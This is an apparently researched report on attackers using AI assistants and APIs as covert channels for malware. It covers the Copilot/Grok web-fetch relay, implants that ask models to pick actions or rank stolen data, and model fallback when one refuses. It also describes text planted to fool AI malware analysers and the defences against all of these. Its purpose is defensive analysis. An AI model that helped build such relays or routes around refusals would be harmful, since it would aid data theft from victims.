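In its technical report, Check Point Research says it disclosed its findings to the security teams at Microsoft and xAI, but doesn't describe their responses. On its company blog, Check Point wrote that Microsoft had confirmed the findings and "implemented changes to address the behavior in Copilot's web-fetch flow". The post mentions no change by xAI.

This is the clearest public statement that Microsoft acted, but it comes from Check Point. Microsoft's reply to the press was vaguer. According to Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns*, a spokesperson thanked the researchers, said attackers on a compromised machine will try to use whatever services are available, and recommended layered security. Techzine did not report a fix.

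Press accounts differ in what they report about Microsoft's and xAI's responses. Gontarek (2026), in *Asystenci AI jako ukryte kanały dla malware*, told Polish readers that Microsoft had already changed its product, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Assistants Used as Covert Command-and-Control Relays* included no response from either company. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), a less authoritative account published on 20 February, also reported the change but said that Microsoft hadn't specified what it was and that xAI hadn't commented publicly.

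Microsoft probably changed Copilot no later than a few days after the report was published. It is unclear whether the change stopped the relay, because neither Microsoft nor Check Point has published details of the change or the results of a new test. Check Point refers only to web fetching, so its statement gives no reason to think that Microsoft also ended anonymous use. There is no public evidence of any change to Grok.

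"Patched" is a slightly misleading word here, because Check Point Research classes the problem as abuse of a service, as Microsoft did with SesameOp, and cites no numbered security advisory for it. Microsoft (2026) does issue such advisories for some Copilot flaws, including CVE-2026-24301, an information-disclosure vulnerability for which it lists an official fix. Customers have no similar entry where they can check whether the relay still works.

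Varonis reported the flaw it found to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fixes on 18 August 2026, about six months after Check Point's report. If the flaw kept working until then, the earlier change to Copilot's web fetching can't have closed every way to send data out through a fetch. Varonis has seen no evidence that attackers exploited the flaw.

### What the attacker still needs

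Before using the relay, an attacker must compromise the machine by some other means and install malware on it. The Hacker News calls this the key prerequisite. That malware can leave the same kinds of traces that exposed GRIDTIDE and SesameOp.

Defenders can also look for programs that open an AI assistant's web page with no obvious reason to do so. Microsoft's search for SesameOp covers only OpenAI's API, but defenders could adapt it to the addresses of Copilot and Grok. The results may be harder to interpret in a company where hundreds of employees open these pages every day.

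The attacker must also run a server that the assistant can reach. Copilot and Grok would not send data to a bare IP address or an unencrypted site, so the researchers had to register a domain and host an encrypted website on it. Investigators who learn the server's name can therefore trace its domain registration and certificate. SesameOp's operators exchanged messages through OpenAI and needed no such server.

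A victim organisation that decrypts its web traffic at a proxy could find the name in the request to the assistant, because the request includes the link to the attacker's site.

The technique also works only if the victim's network allows access to the assistant, and a company that doesn't use the assistant can block it. Check Point Research advises defenders to treat AI sites as high-value exits from the network and to watch for automated or unusual use. This advice is reasonable, though Check Point has a commercial interest in it because it sells a product that inspects this traffic.

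Finally, the assistant has to relay the text correctly every time. A spreadsheet returns exactly the text stored in it, whereas a model composes an answer and may shorten or reword what it found. Beckerich and colleagues ran into a related problem when ChatGPT sometimes left pieces out of the code it wrote for their test program. Copying a short command is much easier, and both assistants did it in Check Point's demonstration, but that doesn't show whether the channel would keep working for months, as GRIDTIDE's did.

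### What the provider could log or limit

Ordinary restrictions on ChatGPT caused Beckerich and colleagues a lot of trouble in 2023. They had planned to use ChatGPT's own web browsing, but OpenAI switched it off in early July. They turned to plugins, but some then disappeared from the plugin list or stopped connecting. Bot checks often interrupted their program and became harder to pass. ChatGPT also capped the number of messages, and the program used one each time it checked for commands or returned a result.

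The researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had intended all of these restrictions as safeguards, but the restrictions made the channel unreliable. A provider could get the same result by deliberately limiting automated sessions, though a cap would do less against an implant that checks in only a few times a day. Bot checks also annoy legitimate users, so a provider can't make them very strict.

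Check Point Research wants providers to address anonymous use by enforcing authentication. A provider could do this for web fetching alone, so visitors could chat without an account but would have to sign in before the assistant opened a link. This would be less convenient for casual users, but the provider could link a series of suspicious fetches to one account and close it.

The record of which sites the assistant fetches may be the most useful evidence the provider has. A person might ask for a summary of an obscure cat site once or twice, but if anonymous sessions from several unrelated companies request the same site at regular intervals, day and night, the provider has good reason to investigate. To detect this pattern, it would need to log the destination, time and session of each request. Neither Microsoft nor xAI has said whether it looks for this. The pattern would be harder to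 spot if an attacker had infected only one machine, and some legitimate programs also check websites on a schedule.

A provider could also restrict which websites an assistant can visit. Beckerich and colleagues suggested allowing only those that meet certain conditions, such as a minimum domain age. This rule would block some legitimate new sites, and people often want an assistant because it can read a page they have just found.

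Check Point Research also asks providers to give companies a better view of how AI models reach outside websites, and more control over it. This would help when employees use an assistant through a company account. An anonymous session isn't tied to a customer account, so it wouldn't normally appear in a company's records even if the infected machine was in the company's office. The provider would have to match the session to the company by network address, or notice the abuse itself.

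### No reported victims

Check Point built a working channel, which is good evidence that the method was feasible with both assistants at the time. The company said on its blog that it had not seen the technique in active campaigns. VPN Central's *Hackers Weaponize Grok and Copilot for Stealth Malware C2 Channels* nevertheless opens by claiming that attackers "now" send C2 traffic through trusted AI platforms, citing Check Point's demonstration. The demonstration is no evidence of that, because only the researchers operated the channel.

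No public report since then describes an attacker using a web assistant as a relay. In July 2026, MITRE still graded the technique Demonstrated rather than Realized. A relay could escape notice for some time, particularly if the provider keeps few records of anonymous sessions. But investigators found both GRIDTIDE and SesameOp through malware on the victims' machines, and they could find a relay's implant the same way. The lack of cases therefore suggests that the method is rare or unused.

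Attackers may also have little reason to use the relay, because online storage is more predictable than a chatbot and doesn't require them to run their own server. The relay would become more attractive if storage providers closed attackers' accounts much faster.

Malware has since used Grok in a different role. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a network of infected Windows machines whose malware prompts Grok to choose from a list of preset actions.

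## CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2: malware that consults AI models

Headline writers often use "AI C2" for any malware that contacts an AI company. The label would cover both SesameOp and x47.c, but SesameOp's operators used OpenAI to deliver their own orders, whereas x47.c queries Grok to decide what to do next. Some other malware uses an AI service only for advice. In either case, malware that consults a model may have a completely separate route to its operator.

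If the AI company closed the account, SesameOp would lose contact with its operators. Malware that only consults a model would lose the model's help, but it might keep stealing data and sending it out by its usual route.

### From LAMEHUG to x47.c

LAMEHUG is the best-documented early case. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, linked it to a phishing campaign in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, attributes it to the Russian military intelligence group APT28 and has confirmed its use in live operations. Qwen's role was fairly small, though, because the operators had already decided what to collect and could have written the Windows commands themselves.

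PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google reported in November 2025, used Gemini to rewrite its code to make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. Google considered the malware an experiment and saw no sign that it could break into a victim's network.

HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, had Gemini write code that downloaded and ran further malware. Google thought one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. The requests looked harmless on their own, and a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful.

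The evidence of real use is better for x47.c, in which Grok picks from preset actions, because Arghire reported a network of infected machines.

### CLOSEDQUORUM: four models and a short menu

CLOSEDQUORUM sends a similar choice to several models at once. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as a Windows implant intended to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman works for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, which published the analysis on 22 September 2026.

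The implant queries up to four commercial models in turn: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each one picks the next action, and the implant carries out the action with the most votes. DeepSeek's choice settles a tie, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). If no model gives a usable answer, the implant waits and tries again.

The menu gives the implant four actions: steal data, hide malicious code inside another running program, arrange to keep running on the machine, or move elsewhere. The last does nothing in the sample Talos analysed, which has no code to carry it out.

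Four models seem to add little to a choice among three actions. An ordinary script could perform all three in a fixed order, and many password stealers already run unattended. Fetterman argues that attackers are handing over a whole phase of the attack, which can then continue while the operator sleeps. CLOSEDQUORUM does allow this, but so would the script. A model would be more useful if there were more actions to choose from and the right choice depended on what the implant found on each machine.

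Fetterman calls the design "LLM-as-C2", where LLM stands for large language model. This stretches the term C2, because CLOSEDQUORUM has no built-in way for a human operator to send it commands once it is running, according to TechSpot. The developer sets the possible actions in advance and the models choose among them, so the AI companies' services don't relay messages between the malware and an operator.

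The stolen data still has to reach a person, and the models play no part in that. CLOSEDQUORUM has a place for a webhook, and Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant* identifies it as a webhook for the chat service Discord. TIC's en la Web's *CLOSEDQUORUM* (2026) also says the data was meant to leave through Discord. Neither is a strong source, but Talos's own detection advice, as quoted by Decipher, names Discord alongside the AI services. The exfiltration route was therefore probably a messaging app, which earlier malware has also used.

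### What Talos could confirm

Talos never saw CLOSEDQUORUM work from start to finish. It confirmed the decision loop by reading the malware's code, and it found development versions that show how the developer builds in keys for the AI services. The public version has placeholders for those keys and a dummy webhook, so it can't get an answer from any of the four models or send stolen data to anyone.

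Fetterman also says that Talos has not confirmed any deployment. Talos used traces in the file to connect the developer to posts on criminal forums about carding (payment-card fraud) going back to 2025. That connection makes an innocent research project less likely, but it doesn't show that the developer finished the tool or used it on a victim.

The code also doesn't show how the models would behave. The developer seems to have expected some refusals or failed responses, since a panel of four models can still reach a decision when one or two don't answer. But if most of them usually refused, the implant would depend on whichever model was least strict, and voting would serve no real purpose.

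CLOSEDQUORUM is good evidence that someone with links to crime has built this kind of decision loop, but it provides no evidence that the loop works well enough to justify the effort of building it.

### NIK C2: the operator's prompts, sent from the victim's machine

NIK C2 is closer to a practical criminal tool and depends much less on AI. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026), a Talos report of 29 October, describes a framework with a control panel for the operator and an implant for Windows machines. The implant can steal passwords, record keystrokes and lock the victim's screen with a ransom demand.

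The implant's C2 is conventional, and none of the operator's orders pass through OpenAI. The implant makes an encrypted connection to the operator's server and has a second connection method in reserve. It tries three sources of server addresses in order, so it can survive the loss of some of them.

One of the implant's commands queries an OpenAI model. The operator enters a prompt in the control panel, for example to have the model analyse stolen data, and the prompt reaches the implant over the ordinary C2 connection. The implant sends it to OpenAI from the victim's machine and returns the answer to the operator's server. The infected machine thus relays data for the operator, whereas in Check Point's experiment Copilot and Grok relayed data for an implant.

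This detour hides the operator from OpenAI. OpenAI records the network address each request comes from, and with NIK C2 that address is the victim's.

The key can belong to the victim too. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that when the operator supplies no key, the implant looks for an OpenAI key already configured on the infected machine. Talos considers this deliberate. OpenAI then charges the victim for the requests, and its access logs show the victim's key. According to Talos, those logs contain nothing attributable to the attacker.

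That fairly describes what happens to the attacker's identity, but OpenAI still receives the text of the prompts. If a key normally used to answer customers' questions about deliveries starts being used to submit somebody's keystrokes, the change is suspicious whoever owns the key, and OpenAI would have good reason to warn the account holder. But it would have little chance of finding the attacker without help from the victim, whose machine holds the implant and whose network has a record of the connection to the attacker's server.

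A company's bill is an unreliable way to detect this kind of malware. Mascellino links to another case in which attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used up $600,000 in credits. Anybody would eventually notice a charge that large, but an operator who sends a few prompts from each infected machine would add very little to the bill, and the extra cost could easily go unnoticed among a busy application's requests.

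If companies give each application its own key and a low spending limit, unexpected requests stand out more, and revoking a key breaks only one application. The usage records are worth checking after any intrusion on a machine that holds an AI key.

Microsoft's search for SesameOp should also help find NIK C2, whichever key the implant uses, because the implant has to contact OpenAI's API itself. But if the operator never uses the AI command, the search will find nothing, even while the implant is stealing passwords.

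Revoking the key would also be much less effective than it was against SesameOp. It would stop the implant's requests to OpenAI on that key, but the operator would still control the machine through the separate server and could supply another key or analyse the stolen data elsewhere. Closing the victim's whole OpenAI account would mostly disrupt the victim.

### How far NIK C2 has spread

Talos says it observed NIK C2 in the wild, where it found at least three versions of the implant and a live server. The name on the server's encryption certificate matched text inside the implant, which is good evidence that the two are connected. From this activity, Talos judged, with moderate confidence, that NIK C2 is a finished, working tool and not just a demonstration.

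The evidence for NIK C2 is much better than the evidence for CLOSEDQUORUM. A live server suggests that somebody is using the framework or preparing to, but we can't tell from it how many machines that person controls or how often anyone uses the AI command.

Raghuprasad argues that analysing data during the intrusion removes the delays that used to give defenders time to detect an attack. It probably shortens some of those delays, because a model can sort through a lot of stolen data faster than a person can. But attackers could always use a stolen password immediately. The operator could also have given the same data to a model on another computer, so running the requests through the victim's machine does more to hide the operator than to save time.

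### VOLTA: a model that values the haul

Two days after the NIK C2 report, Talos published an analysis of VOLTA, a password stealer that uses an AI model after the theft. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how VOLTA builds a profile of the victim from the stolen data, including their home address, employer and online accounts. It sends the profile to the model, which ranks the victim's assets by how much money a criminal could make from them but has no control over the infected machine.

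The requests go through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to models from many companies. VOLTA uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by default. If Claude refuses, VOLTA tries Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fetterman infers from this that the developer expected refusals and planned for them.

If all three models refused, the operator would lose the ranking but still receive the victim's passwords and payment cards. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) explains that VOLTA sends stolen data through Telegram at three points. The first batch, which includes the passwords and cards, leaves as soon as the stealer has run and before any model receives the profile. The second includes the model's assessment, and the third adds receipts from the victim's Gmail account.

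The attacker also doesn't need to run a server for VOLTA, because Telegram and OpenRouter supply everything it needs. The developer fills in the Telegram channel and the API keys separately for each copy. Talos thinks this may mean that the developer sells custom versions or a kit for making them. If so, closing one Telegram channel or revoking one key might stop only one customer.

### What the malware has to reveal

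Malware that consults a commercial model leaves evidence that ordinary malware does not, because it needs a key for each service it uses and each key is linked to an account. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer would need up to four keys. Using several providers protects the implant if one refuses a request, but it also gives more companies a chance to notice it. NIK C2 partly avoids this problem by using the victim's key, and the LAMEHUG operators probably did something similar, since Google thinks they used stolen keys.

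Its requests also have to be readable, unlike SesameOp's encrypted orders. Analysts often work out a program's purpose slowly, by following what its code does. In VOLTA's case, they could read what the operator wanted to know about each victim in the instructions to the model.

The provider can also read the requests. If they go through a service such as OpenRouter, both OpenRouter and the company that made the model could recognise the content. OpenRouter has the customer's account, but the model's maker probably sees only a request arriving from OpenRouter, so it might need OpenRouter's help to identify the customer.

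Refusals are a less dependable obstacle. They can break an attack that relies on one strict model, and malware developers have to write extra code to handle them. But developers can switch to a more permissive model, which is easy on a service that offers many models under one account. Harmless-looking requests such as HONESTCUE's may not trigger a refusal at all.

Decipher quotes a longer list of weaknesses in CLOSEDQUORUM's design, which also includes limits on how often a customer can query a model and answers in the wrong format. These problems are harder to fix in an implant than in a chatbot on a company's website, because the implant runs on a stranger's machine and its operator may never learn why it stalled.

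Defenders can also use the unusual combination of connections to detect the malware. Talos points out that a legitimate program may well contact DeepSeek, Gemini or Discord. Far fewer programs contact several such services and also read the part of Windows that holds login secrets. Blocking one AI company's address would be cruder, and if the malware consults a panel of four models, the block might change the result of a vote without stopping the malware.

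### Hunting for the traces with CAIRN

Talos built a research toolkit around these traces and released it with the CLOSEDQUORUM report. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Introducing CAIRN* that the toolkit searches information about files, so an analyst doesn't have to download or run the malware. This includes text extracted from the file, antivirus labels and records of what the file did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious programs.

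CAIRN starts with up to 24 filters. Some look for the addresses of AI companies' APIs, and others for signs of embedded prompts or tool calls. One searches for text that an attacker might include to make AI malware analysis systems classify a file as harmless. Another looks for software that runs a model on the infected machine itself. Such malware would need no provider's key and leave nothing in a provider's logs, so it could be found only in the file or on the machine.

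The filters collect far too many files, because legitimate programs that use OpenAI also contain OpenAI's address. CAIRN then sorts the files with three levels of rules. The first establishes only that a file has AI-related traces. The second looks for combinations that suggest malicious use, such as AI traces alongside a known C2 method. The third matches a file to a named malware family.

CAIRN can also group files with similar traces and link those that share features such as a domain or submitter. An analyst who finds one suspicious file can use these links to look for earlier versions or other tools by the same developer.

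Searching collections of files turned up both CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA. This approach has a different bias from the investigations that led to GRIDTIDE and SesameOp, which began on a victim's machine. It can find an unfinished experiment as easily as malware in daily use. That can give defenders an early warning, but they can tell little from the file about whether anyone has used it in an attack. The approach also misses malware that nobody has submitted to those collections.

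Little AI-enabled malware has been found so far. When Fetterman reviewed the field about a year after LAMEHUG, he found roughly nine named families, including research prototypes, according to TechSpot. He had expected a boom. Through CAIRN, he found about 20 more samples, but its definition of AI-integrated malware also covers programs that attack AI systems or steal their credentials, so the number that let a model choose their next step must be smaller.

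The table includes SesameOp for comparison. SesameOp is the only one of these cases in which the AI service is known to have carried messages between an operator and an implant.

| Family | Role of the AI service | Actual route for orders and stolen data | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Stored messages; no model involved | Both through OpenAI's storage | One confirmed intrusion |
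| LAMEHUG / PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen wrote Windows commands | Commands from the model; data to the attackers' own servers | Confirmed in a campaign against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrote the malware's code | No known C2 through Gemini | Experimental; no confirmed victims |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini wrote code for the next stage | No known C2 through Gemini; the code fetched further malware from elsewhere | Appeared to be in testing |
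| x47.c | Grok chose from preset actions | At least some actions came from Grok's answers | Reported as a network of infected machines |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four models voted on the next action | No orders from a human; data probably meant for Discord | No confirmed deployment and no complete run |
| NIK C2 | OpenAI's model answered the operator's prompts | Both through the operator's own servers | Samples in circulation and a live server |
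| VOLTA | A model ranked the victim's assets | Data through Telegram | Mature sample, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Infostealer VOLTA lässt Claude Beute bewerten*, dates to 11 October 2026 |

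## A trojan that imitated an AI API, and what network defences can catch

On 18 November 2025 Akamai, a content delivery and security company, described a trojan that disguised its traffic as calls to an AI model. The trojan sent this traffic to the attackers' own server, not to an AI company, using a web address that copied part of the address of OpenAI's API.

*What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025) describes a file that Akamai's threat-hunting team found while looking for malware that used language models in new ways. VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus products, already listed the file as malicious. Gilvarg expected it to be something like LAMEHUG, which used a language model to write its commands.

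The trojan first tries to connect to a numerical IP address. If that fails, it contacts a cloud function, a small program that the Chinese company Tencent runs on its servers whenever a request arrives. The attackers gave the function an address with the same ending as OpenAI's chat-completion API, which programs use to send a model a conversation and get the next reply. Many other AI companies use the same ending, so it has become familiar in network records.

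### How the format gave it away

A program calling a chat-completion API normally sends the name of a model, a list of messages and a key that identifies the customer. The trojan instead sent only a block of encoded text describing the infected machine. It also expected a reply in a format that no ordinary chat API would return.

Gilvarg acknowledges that the attackers could in theory have put a model behind their address, but he concluded that they had chosen the address as camouflage. To see how unusual the trojan's requests were, Akamai looked at similar addresses in its customers' traffic. It found 151, and every conversation with them somewhat resembled the usual format. Some used a different name for the list of messages, but none looked like the trojan's.

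That comparison supports checking the format, but it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate because Gilvarg doesn't say how many requests Akamai examined or how many an automatic check would have flagged. The format is also an informal convention among developers, so a legitimate company can depart from it. The check would also miss malware that imitates the format carefully.

The disguise would have fooled a fairly narrow group, mainly people or products that record full web addresses but don't examine the rest of the request. TLS encrypts everything in an address after the server's name, so a defender who doesn't decrypt traffic sees a connection to a Tencent server but not the part that resembles OpenAI's address. A defender who decrypts the traffic and reads the request can see that the format is wrong.

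Gilvarg concludes that the attackers hid their data in traffic "destined for legitimate LLM services", but his own analysis shows that the traffic went to the attackers' function. This matters to defenders because the account to close was with Tencent, not OpenAI.

The trojan let the attackers fully control a machine, including running commands, copying files and taking screenshots. Akamai also found older versions from May and September 2025 that used a different server. Akamai named no victim and reported no case in which the traffic itself triggered an alert.

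### How far each defence reaches

Network defenders have several ways to look for AI services used as covert channels, and most work against only some of the five roles.

| Defence | Stored messages | Relay | Model as decision-maker | Imitated AI service | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI domains | Cuts the channel | Cuts the channel | Cuts off the model, but not other routes | No effect, unless the organisation allows only listed sites | Disables the agent altogether |
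| Linking connections to programs | Good lead | Good lead | Good lead | Only if the search goes beyond known AI addresses | Weak, because the program is approved |
| Decrypting traffic | Shows odd use, even if the messages are encrypted | Shows the attacker's site | Shows the prompts | Shows the wrong format | Can show the data leaving |
| Data-loss filters | Miss encrypted results | Catch recognisable data | Catch recognisable data in prompts | Miss encoded results | Catch recognisable data |
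| Tenant restrictions | Stop outside accounts, if they cover the API | Need a separate block on anonymous use | Stop outside keys, but not the victim's own | No effect | Little effect |

### Blocking AI domains

The simplest defence is to block machines that don't need AI from contacting AI companies. On a database server this disrupts almost nothing and would have cut SesameOp's route through OpenAI, but on staff laptops it can take away a tool that people use all day. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that blocking tools without first finding out who uses them pushes staff towards personal devices, where the company sees even less.

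Blocking AI services involves many addresses besides those of companies that provide their own models. Canale and Soulis catalogued 184 addresses and address ranges, of which only 50 belong to those companies. Another 25 belong to services such as OpenRouter, which VOLTA used to reach models from several companies. Eight belong to sites that also have other uses, including Hugging Face, which LAMEHUG used. Blocking Hugging Face may cut off a company's own data scientists.

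A blocklist of AI companies doesn't stop malware that imitates an AI API, because the attacker's server isn't on the list. An allowlist, which permits only named destinations, would have stopped the Akamai trojan from reaching Tencent unless the victim company had approved Tencent's cloud functions. Allowlists are practical on servers that contact the same few destinations every day, but on laptops somebody has to keep approving new sites while staff wait.

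### Linking connections to programs

Microsoft's search for SesameOp relies on identifying which program contacted OpenAI, and the same method works for other AI services. Network equipment can usually identify only the machine that made the connection, not the program. The program can be identified on the machine itself with Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows that can record each program that starts, the connections it makes and the server names it looks up.

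Canale and Soulis suggest using these records to flag any program that looks up an AI service and then starts a command shell. LAMEHUG would probably trigger this rule. They didn't test it, and an organisation using it would have to collect and store a great many records.

A detector would also need to know the AI service's name. Canale and Soulis make this point with pairs of scripts they call behavioural twins. One script calls a model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. The other differs only in its destination, an ordinary software library site. The two behave identically, though only the first uses AI, so a detector that ignores the destination has to flag both or neither.

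The Akamai trojan is a malicious case of the same problem. It did not connect to a known AI service, so a rule that only checks traffic to listed AI addresses would have missed it.

### A detector tested on one workstation

Canale and Soulis combined the two kinds of evidence in Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program for finding AI agents that staff have installed without approval. Every hour it checks which programs are running, what they are connected to, which AI tools are installed or configured, and what has run recently. It doesn't read prompts. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

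The researchers designed it for well-meaning employees and say it can't catch someone determined to hide. It is still useful evidence about malware, because an implant, like the home-made scripts that are the hardest agents to find, has no installer or product name.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on the first author's laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which called a real AI service with an invalid key every five seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell. For comparison, they ran nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins and ordinary developer jobs such as downloading and building software. Agent Detector scanned each agent and workload three times within about half a minute of its start. The researchers repeated the test five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. They counted an agent as found if the detector caught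 it in most runs.

With ordinary rights, Agent Detector found all 12 agents, though it found two of them in only three of five runs, and it flagged none of the nine harmless workloads. With administrator rights, it found 11 agents. A detector that looked only for the names of known AI programs found none, because all the agents were home-made.

Two rules based only on behaviour did worse than Agent Detector. They flagged programs that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. One detected nine agents and the other ten, but each also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads: all three twins and a routine software installation.

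These results overstate how well Agent Detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had changed it after earlier versions made mistakes on some of the same tests, so those tests could no longer show how it would handle new cases. Nine harmless workloads are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in nine, the true rate could still be about a third, by the same 95% method the researchers use for their other figures.

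The timing of the scans also helped the detector. Agent Detector usually uses Windows' temporary record of recent name lookups to identify which AI service a program has contacted, and that record expires within minutes. When the researchers left 12 agents connected for six minutes each, the detector could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. Anthropic was an exception in the main tests because it publishes addresses reserved for its API, so the detector could identify those connections without the temporary record.

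An agent that connected only intermittently was even harder to detect. The detector scanned at random moments and found it 15 times out of 40. SesameOp spent much of its time waiting, so an hourly scan could easily have missed it. Microsoft's search has an advantage because it uses a continuous record of connections.

Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual Linux system on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted server. The last case is the most relevant to the Akamai trojan. Agent Detector ignores connections from web browsers by design, leaving them to the company's proxy, so it could also miss an implant that opens Copilot or Grok in a browser.

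Scanning uses very little computing power. Each scan took about 0.15 seconds, and the daily total was less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop. Privacy is a bigger concern, because hourly scans produce a timeline of when each employee uses an agent, even if they don't read prompts. Canale and Soulis advise European employers to assume that they need a formal data-protection assessment.

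### Decrypting traffic and filtering data

A company can route its web traffic through a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts each request. This is the only network defence that clearly exposes an imitation like the Akamai trojan's. The proxy can also show the attacker's site in a request to a web assistant, or the prompts that malware sends to a model.

The proxy couldn't have read SesameOp's encrypted commands, but it could have detected that the implant created assistants and never ran them. A defender would have had to know that this was odd, because proxies don't come with a rule for every AI product, and the products change quickly.

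The company must install its own certificate on every machine, and the proxy then handles staff passwords and private messages in readable form. Some programs do not work with the proxy. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps accept only certain certificates, so administrators must add their own to the apps' list. Claude Code is easier to inspect because, according to Anthropic, it trusts the machine's installed certificates by default. The proxy can inspect traffic from laptops outside the office only if that traffic still goes through it.

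Data-loss filters search the decrypted traffic for sensitive material, such as card numbers or client records. They mainly catch plain-text leaks, such as a customer list that an employee pastes into a chatbot or a hijacked agent puts in a tool call. They would miss SesameOp's encrypted results and the Akamai trojan's encoded ones. They would be more likely to catch VOLTA's readable profiles, though the stolen passwords leave by another route.

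Data filters can also miss small leaks, which matter because a password may be only a few characters long. AdminDroid, a software vendor, warns on its blog that short copied snippets sometimes get past the filters in Microsoft's Entra. This is thin evidence, but it fits how such filters work, because a few words give them less to match.

### Admitting only the company's own accounts

Blocking an AI company outright is a poor choice for an organisation that pays for its products. The organisation can use tenant restrictions instead. Its proxy adds a list of approved tenants (customers' separate areas within the provider's service) to each request, and the provider refuses requests from any other account.

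This is a promising defence against malware that carries its own API key. A company could keep using Claude while blocking an implant that logs in to the attacker's Anthropic account. According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the control covers API keys as well as the website, the desktop app and the tokens that programs use after a person signs in. It is available to Enterprise customers and to organisations that use Anthropic's developer console.

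OpenAI's version covers less traffic because OpenAI tells administrators to apply it only to requests for chatgpt.com, and programs call the API at a different address. SesameOp used the API, so this control would not have blocked it. OpenAI's instructions include no equivalent for API keys.

The same difference appears in Microsoft's documentation for Global Secure Access, a service that can filter a company's web traffic. Entra Diff, which tracks changes to that documentation, reproduces a list of supported services in *Configure Custom Headers* (2026). The entry for Claude includes its API, while the entry for ChatGPT covers only chatgpt.com and its subdomains. The custom headers feature was still in preview at the end of August 2026 and required the company to decrypt its traffic, according to Entra Diff's *How to configure custom HTTP headers in Global Secure Access* (2026).

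Anonymous visitors need separate treatment because they have no account to check. OpenAI tells administrators to block the part of ChatGPT's site that serves people who haven't logged in. Trend Micro documents a restriction for Microsoft Copilot that lets a company admit only accounts from its own domain. Check Point's relay used Copilot without an account, so a company worried about that method should test whether its restriction also blocks anonymous visitors.

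Malware that uses the victim's own key, as NIK C2 can, is a harder problem because the company has approved the account. OpenAI lets customers restrict the network addresses from which their API keys work. That helps when a thief uses a stolen key elsewhere, but NIK C2's requests may come from an approved address.

Tenant restrictions cannot stop a trojan that imitates an AI API, because the attacker's server can ignore the list of tenants. A hijacked agent normally uses an approved account, so the restrictions usually do not stop it either. They would help if an injected instruction made the agent send data to the attacker's account at the same provider. Otherwise, the organisation needs controls inside the agent's own runtime.

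The restriction also works only on traffic that passes through the proxy. In its instructions for government customers, Anthropic warns that a device off the network can still reach other tenants. It tells administrators to make the proxy replace any list already in a request rather than add a second one, which can let a program get around the restriction.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Some researchers have tried to learn what an AI session contains without decrypting it. Encryption hides the words, but an observer can still see the size and timing of each packet, or small unit of network data. Many chatbots send an answer a few characters at a time as the model writes it, so the packet sizes and timings form a detailed pattern.

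McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used this pattern to guess what people were asking about. They sent 28 commercial models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

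*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that identifies AI agents from their network traffic. Web searches, image generation and running code each leave a different pattern of bursts and pauses. When all the traffic came from 50 known agents, AgentPrint scored 0.866 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The median score for each agent stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added agents the system hadn't seen before.

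Traffic patterns can also reveal which model produced an answer. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) distinguished between ten models with 97.7% accuracy, averaged across the models, and between 20 models with about 92% accuracy. They ran open-weight models on their own server rather than using cloud services, and the classifier always chose from a known list. Real traffic is messier, and even in the laboratory, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93% to about 70%.

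These researchers were studying a threat to privacy, and none of them tested whether the method could find malware. Identifying an AI session seems unlikely to be enough to detect malware or a hijacked agent. LAMEHUG really did connect to Qwen. A relay that uses Copilot asks it to summarise a web page, so the request looks like an ordinary user's. An approved agent would probably keep much of its usual traffic pattern after an attacker hijacked it.

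SesameOp, by contrast, never ran a model, so it wouldn't have produced the stream of small packets that these classifiers learned to recognise. The Akamai trojan probably wouldn't have either. A defender might therefore look for traffic that appears to come from a chat API but lacks this streaming pattern. The idea would be worth testing, though many legitimate programs request the whole answer at once, and their traffic would lack the pattern too.

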